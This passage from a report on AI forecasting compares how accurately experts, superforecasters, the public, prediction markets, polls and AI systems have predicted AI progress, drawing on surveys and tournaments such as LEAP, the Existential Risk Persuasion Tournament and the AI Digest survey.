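In a separate survey of more than 4,000 researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, because a researcher can see a 10% chance of disaster in the distant future and still worry more about misinformation today.

Survey forecasts of company valuations can be compared directly with prices. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a round in which the LEAP panel made such forecasts.

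### When everyone answers the same question

The LEAP results are the best place to look for real disagreement, because its groups answer identical questions:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks? | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Will AI's effect on the US over 20 years be positive? | 57.5% say yes | 69.8% | 42.0% |

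Experts and superforecasters differ by only three years on when AGI will arrive. The public expects slower progress than they do and is less hopeful about the results, and different definitions can't explain the public's disagreement with them.

Experts differ from one another much more than they differ, as a group, from superforecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025, a quarter of LEAP's experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve or help to solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts made up about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half. So when the median forecast is 2050, many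 experts are still confident of an earlier or later date.

Most of the panel's forecasts also implied much slower progress than AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Some of that gap probably reflects real disagreement, and not just a loosely defined term, since the panel expected slower progress on many specific questions.

It is harder to say whether published researchers are more optimistic than LEAP's experts. The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts expect AI to do every task, including physical ones, eight years before LEAP's experts expect AGI, even though LEAP's definition of AGI is easier to meet. But on the occupations question, the researchers' date is 48 years later than LEAP's, so the eight-year gap may not reflect a real disagreement. AI Impacts could resolve this by asking some of its respondents LEAP's question.

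An exchange could allow a similar comparison for traders by listing a contract that pays if most LEAP panelists agree by 2035 that AGI exists. The long wait for a payout would still distort the contract's price, but traders and experts would at least be forecasting the same event.

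## Which forecasters have been right about AI so far?

Experts have forecast AI progress better than superforecasters, but both groups greatly underestimated it. People who follow AI closely predicted most of AI's 2025 test scores fairly well, yet they expected only about half the revenue that AI companies earned. Most of this evidence comes from about fifteen questions, so it is a weak guide to who will be right about AGI.

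### Is betting better than asking?

The best comparison of markets and polls comes from a forecasting tournament on world events, such as elections and the spread of Ebola, rather than on AI. A research agency of the American intelligence services ran the tournament from 2011 to 2015. The psychologist Pavel Atanasov and his colleagues used two seasons of it for an experiment, published in 2017 as *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a prediction market or a "prediction poll" and collected forecasts of 261 events. People in the market traded with play money and competed on earnings. People in the polls stated probabilities, alone or in teams, and competed on Brier scores.

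Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll answers. But the team polls beat the market when the researchers gave more weight to recent answers and to people with good records, and then moved the combined forecast away from 50%. That last step corrects for caution. If several people each know a different reason to expect an event, they may all say 70%, although someone who knew all the reasons would say more. The correction turns an average forecast p into

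pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

With a at 1.5, the value for ordinary teams in a later season, 70% becomes 78%.

Atanasov writes in *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* (Scientific American) that the polls reduced errors by 10–20%. One reason is that some people are reliably better forecasters, and about twenty questions are enough to start identifying them. Good forecasters also revise their estimates often and in small steps, so the researchers could give people who did this more weight before they had earned anything in a market. Another reason is that traders have to judge how much they know compared with other traders, which people do badly. The polls had their biggest advantage early in long-running questions, and many questions about AI run for years.

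How answers are combined seems to matter more than whether people bet on them. In another experiment from the same tournament, traders had to state their own probability before each trade. *Are markets more accurate than polls* (2019) reports that these probabilities, when combined well, were at least as accurate as the market's prices.

Choosing the right forecasters matters too. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared superforecasters with larger, less selective crowds on 136 questions. Its Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5, instead of the 0.25 it would score on the 0-to-1 scale.

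| Method | Larger crowd | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Team poll | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

Superforecasters' scores were about 21% better, while the gap between markets and polls could have been chance. The market in this comparison had an automated dealer that always quoted a price. In an earlier season, that design had beaten a market where people could trade only with each other, especially on questions with few traders. This is another reason to be wary of thinly traded AI contracts.

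None of this shows that polls would beat a market with thousands of traders and large sums of real money. The company Good Judgment says in *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* that its superforecasters have beaten Polymarket at predicting central banks' decisions, but it has a financial interest because it sells those forecasts.

### The surprises after 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, in what it called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some of the questions were about AI's performance over the next few years. The table gives the probability that each group put on what then happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

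| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, the experts' forecasts would imply a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four outcomes would happen, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. The results would then favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

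But the four questions are far from independent, because language models improved at all these tasks together. Someone who underestimated how fast the models would improve was likely to be wrong on all four. If the four results count as a single surprise, they favour the experts by a factor of only two to four.

The experts may also have done better on the AI questions because they were more optimistic about technology in general, which could be mistaken for skill at forecasting AI. That optimism would have made their forecasts about climate technology worse. In the same tournament, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also expected far more carbon capture from the air than companies achieved, and the experts were again further off.

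The institute's full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across the 38 questions that had settled by mid-2025. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that recent trends would continue. Many questions were about rare events or slow trends, which are easy to predict with such rules. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the rule that recent trends would continue.

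The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose views on human extinction to trust, but it found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their views on extinction. The tournament's next AI questions settle in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Experts gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### Do experts know better?

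Before the tournament, there was little reason to assume that superforecasters would beat experts on AI. People often claim that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information, a figure repeated in Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022) traces the figure to a study that compared the analysts' prediction market with the most accurate of many methods for combining forecasts. That method used forecasts from thousands of ordinary forecasters as well as superforecasters. When both groups used prediction markets, the analysts did about as well as the forecasters.

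The same review found few fair comparisons of forecasters with experts. In the best of these, forecasters and health professionals performed similarly. The reviewers suggested, with only 40% confidence, that expertise might matter more in machine learning, because predicting what larger models will be able to do requires some understanding of how they work. The four AI results are consistent with that suggestion.

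Superforecasters may since have become more accurate than experts. In the LEAP survey, experts expected AI to master eight-hour software tasks in 2030, and superforecasters expected it two years sooner. The experts' date would be right only if the length of task that AI can handle, as measured by METR, took about three years to double. That length had just doubled in three weeks. One jump doesn't establish a trend, but the experts' date looks too late unless progress slows sharply. This is only an early indication, because most of LEAP's other forecasts described earlier are for 2030 or beyond.

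### Forecasting one year of AI

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the answers 421 people gave at the start of 2025 to a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Most respondents had heard of the survey through the site's newsletter or social media posts. Half of all respondents expected AI to be able to do every human task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

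| Question | When people answered | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research; 1 = human expert) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
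| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were good overall. Two cells show a second score because OpenAI's o3 model raised the record around the time of the survey. Many respondents therefore knew that the FrontierMath score had jumped to 24%, which made 40% easier to guess. Some underestimated the Cybench score because they thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores in hacking.

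Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They put 60% on a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the Brier score is

(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) ÷ 3 = 0.26,

slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to conclude much from that.

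The revenue forecast had the largest error in dollars, partly because the survey used old data. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure, so the old data explains about 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was actually 4.8-fold.

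So even enthusiasts underestimated how much customers would pay for AI and overestimated how much the public would worry about it. Benchmark scores are easier to forecast than either, because forecasters can extrapolate from past scores, but they are a poor guide to AI's social effects. RE-Bench's tasks are clearly defined and give quick feedback, unlike most research, so someone could predict its score exactly and still be wrong about whether AI can replace researchers.

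Respondents who expected AI to master every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who gave later dates, so a correct forecast of next year's scores is little reason to trust someone's date for AGI.

AI Futures Project has also graded its own predictions in *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI soon automates its own development. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion, while SWE-bench scores rose more slowly than predicted. The length of coding task that AI could handle grew 1.04 times as fast as in the group's main model, but only 0.66 times as fast as implied by a graph it had published with an error. The group thinks a forecast from its newer model would have fallen between those two forecasts.

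### Have investors done any better?

Investors rarely publish forecasts that we can score, and financial analysts' best-known forecasts are made only a few weeks ahead. Nvidia's revenue in the middle of the autumn 2026 sell-off was well above analysts' expectations, but this is little evidence of whether they had foreseen the boom, because companies tell analysts roughly what to expect before each set of results and have reason to choose figures they can beat. A fairer test would compare several years of forecasts of revenue and data-centre spending, each made at least a year ahead, with a simple rule such as "the same growth as last year".

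Few investors in September 2025 can have expected Anthropic's valuation to rise as much as it did by its listing, or they would have bid the price up sooner. This is only partial evidence of how well investors have forecast AI, because Anthropic is an unusually successful company.

Anthropic's valuation rose more slowly than its revenue. Similarly, OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2025 was ahead of the *AI 2027* prediction, but its valuation was behind. Investors' caution will prove correct if growth slows or competition cuts profits.

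The investor Nathan Benaich publishes yearly predictions in the State of AI Report and marks each one as a hit or a miss. The 2024 edition correctly predicted that competitors would not significantly weaken Nvidia's position. It also predicted that investment in humanoid robots would decline, but that investment rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. The predictions don't include probabilities, so bold and safe guesses count the same.

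### One question on three sites

People forecast the 2025 FrontierMath score on a market and a platform as well as in the survey. The result was 40.7%.

- The survey's 421 respondents had a median forecast of 40%.
- Five forecasters on Metaculus' *AI Survey* gave 14%.
- Traders on Manifold put a 12% chance on the correct range, 40–45%, in *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025*. They put 38% on a score of 65% or more, and their odds imply a median of about 56%.

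The survey was much more accurate, but the comparison was not fair. The Manifold prices are undated, and traders opened this version of the market after scores had risen faster than expected. The Metaculus forecasts date from early 2025 and come from only five people. On three other questions that both the survey and the Metaculus forecasters answered, the survey was closer for RE-Bench and OSWorld, and the Metaculus forecasters were closer for SWE-bench Verified. A fair comparison would need forecasts recorded on the same days and enough people on each site.

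### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast short-term events about as well as the best human forecasters. Most of these systems are ordinary language models with added software that makes them search the news, work through a question in steps and combine several answers.

*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses, covers results up to May 2026. Later results are reported in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

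| When | Result |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | Metaculus's professional forecasters score higher than a team of the best AI systems in four quarterly contests |
| October 2025 | Superforecasters have a Brier score of 0.081 on ForecastBench, a continuing test, and the best AI model 0.101 |
| Spring 2026 | An AI system comes third in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest |
| July 2026 | The Forecasting Research Institute can no longer tell the best AI systems from skilled people on ForecastBench |
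| 5 September 2026 | AI systems come first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup |

Forecasters were also too cautious about AI's forecasting ability. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models without the extra software would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. The review estimates that this software is worth about nine months of progress. That summer, Metaculus users still gave AI only a 15% chance of winning the season's cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

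A single cup is weak evidence because it has only about fifty questions and hundreds of entrants, so luck plays a large part. Only two of the ten best people in the spring cup were also in the top ten partway through the summer one. ForecastBench is better evidence because it has far more questions, and nobody knows the answers when the systems make their forecasts. Earlier claims that AI had caught up mostly relied on questions about past events, where the answer may have been in the model's training data or search results.

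The start-ups prefer to point to their profits. One developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch, another start-up, made 6% on $100,000 between June and September. Among thousands of accounts, a few will do extremely well by luck, and we hear about those. A system can also make money without forecasting better than the best people, because it can check hundreds of neglected contracts for mistakes. The Preseen developer told Astral Codex Ten that he could not repeat his gains, since he had already taken most of the easy money.

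AI systems are less proven on other kinds of question. About a year before Astral Codex Ten published *The AI Forecasting Agenda* in November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they did much worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts at the institute thought AI had improved but was still behind superforecasters. Forecasts of events decades away are even harder to check. Two systems put the chance of a verified treaty between the United States and China to slow AI at 1% and 2.2%. Their agreement is only weak evidence that the estimates are right, since both may have relied on similar models and articles.

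Researchers also disagree about how much better forecasts can get. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who doubt that superintelligence is near, predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because most of the remaining error is due to chance. Daniel Reeves supports a similar view with a 2010 study he co-wrote, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for film takings. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* replies that sports leagues try hard to keep matches unpredictable, so even a large gain in skill would produce only a small improvement in sports forecasts. The blog gives about a 70% chance that AI will become far better at forecasting than the best people.

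### What is a human crowd still worth?

An AI forecast from FutureSearch took five minutes and cost $8, while a team of superforecasters can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars. For a question that settles within a few months, there is now little reason to pay for the team unless its members know something that the AI can't find.

People can still improve a combined forecast if their errors differ from the AI's. Suppose 100 people each have a typical error of 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the average of their forecasts has a typical error of 1 point (10 ÷ √100). If the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.5, the typical error of the average is about 7 points, and adding more people hardly reduces it.

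In an experiment with 991 people, cited in *AI forecasting in 2026*, an AI assistant made forecasts 24–28% more accurate, so most people have good reason to use one. But forecasters who all consult the same few AI models are likely to make more similar mistakes, so combining their forecasts can become less useful even as each forecaster becomes more accurate. Platforms could measure this effect by recording each person's estimate before and after they consult an AI.
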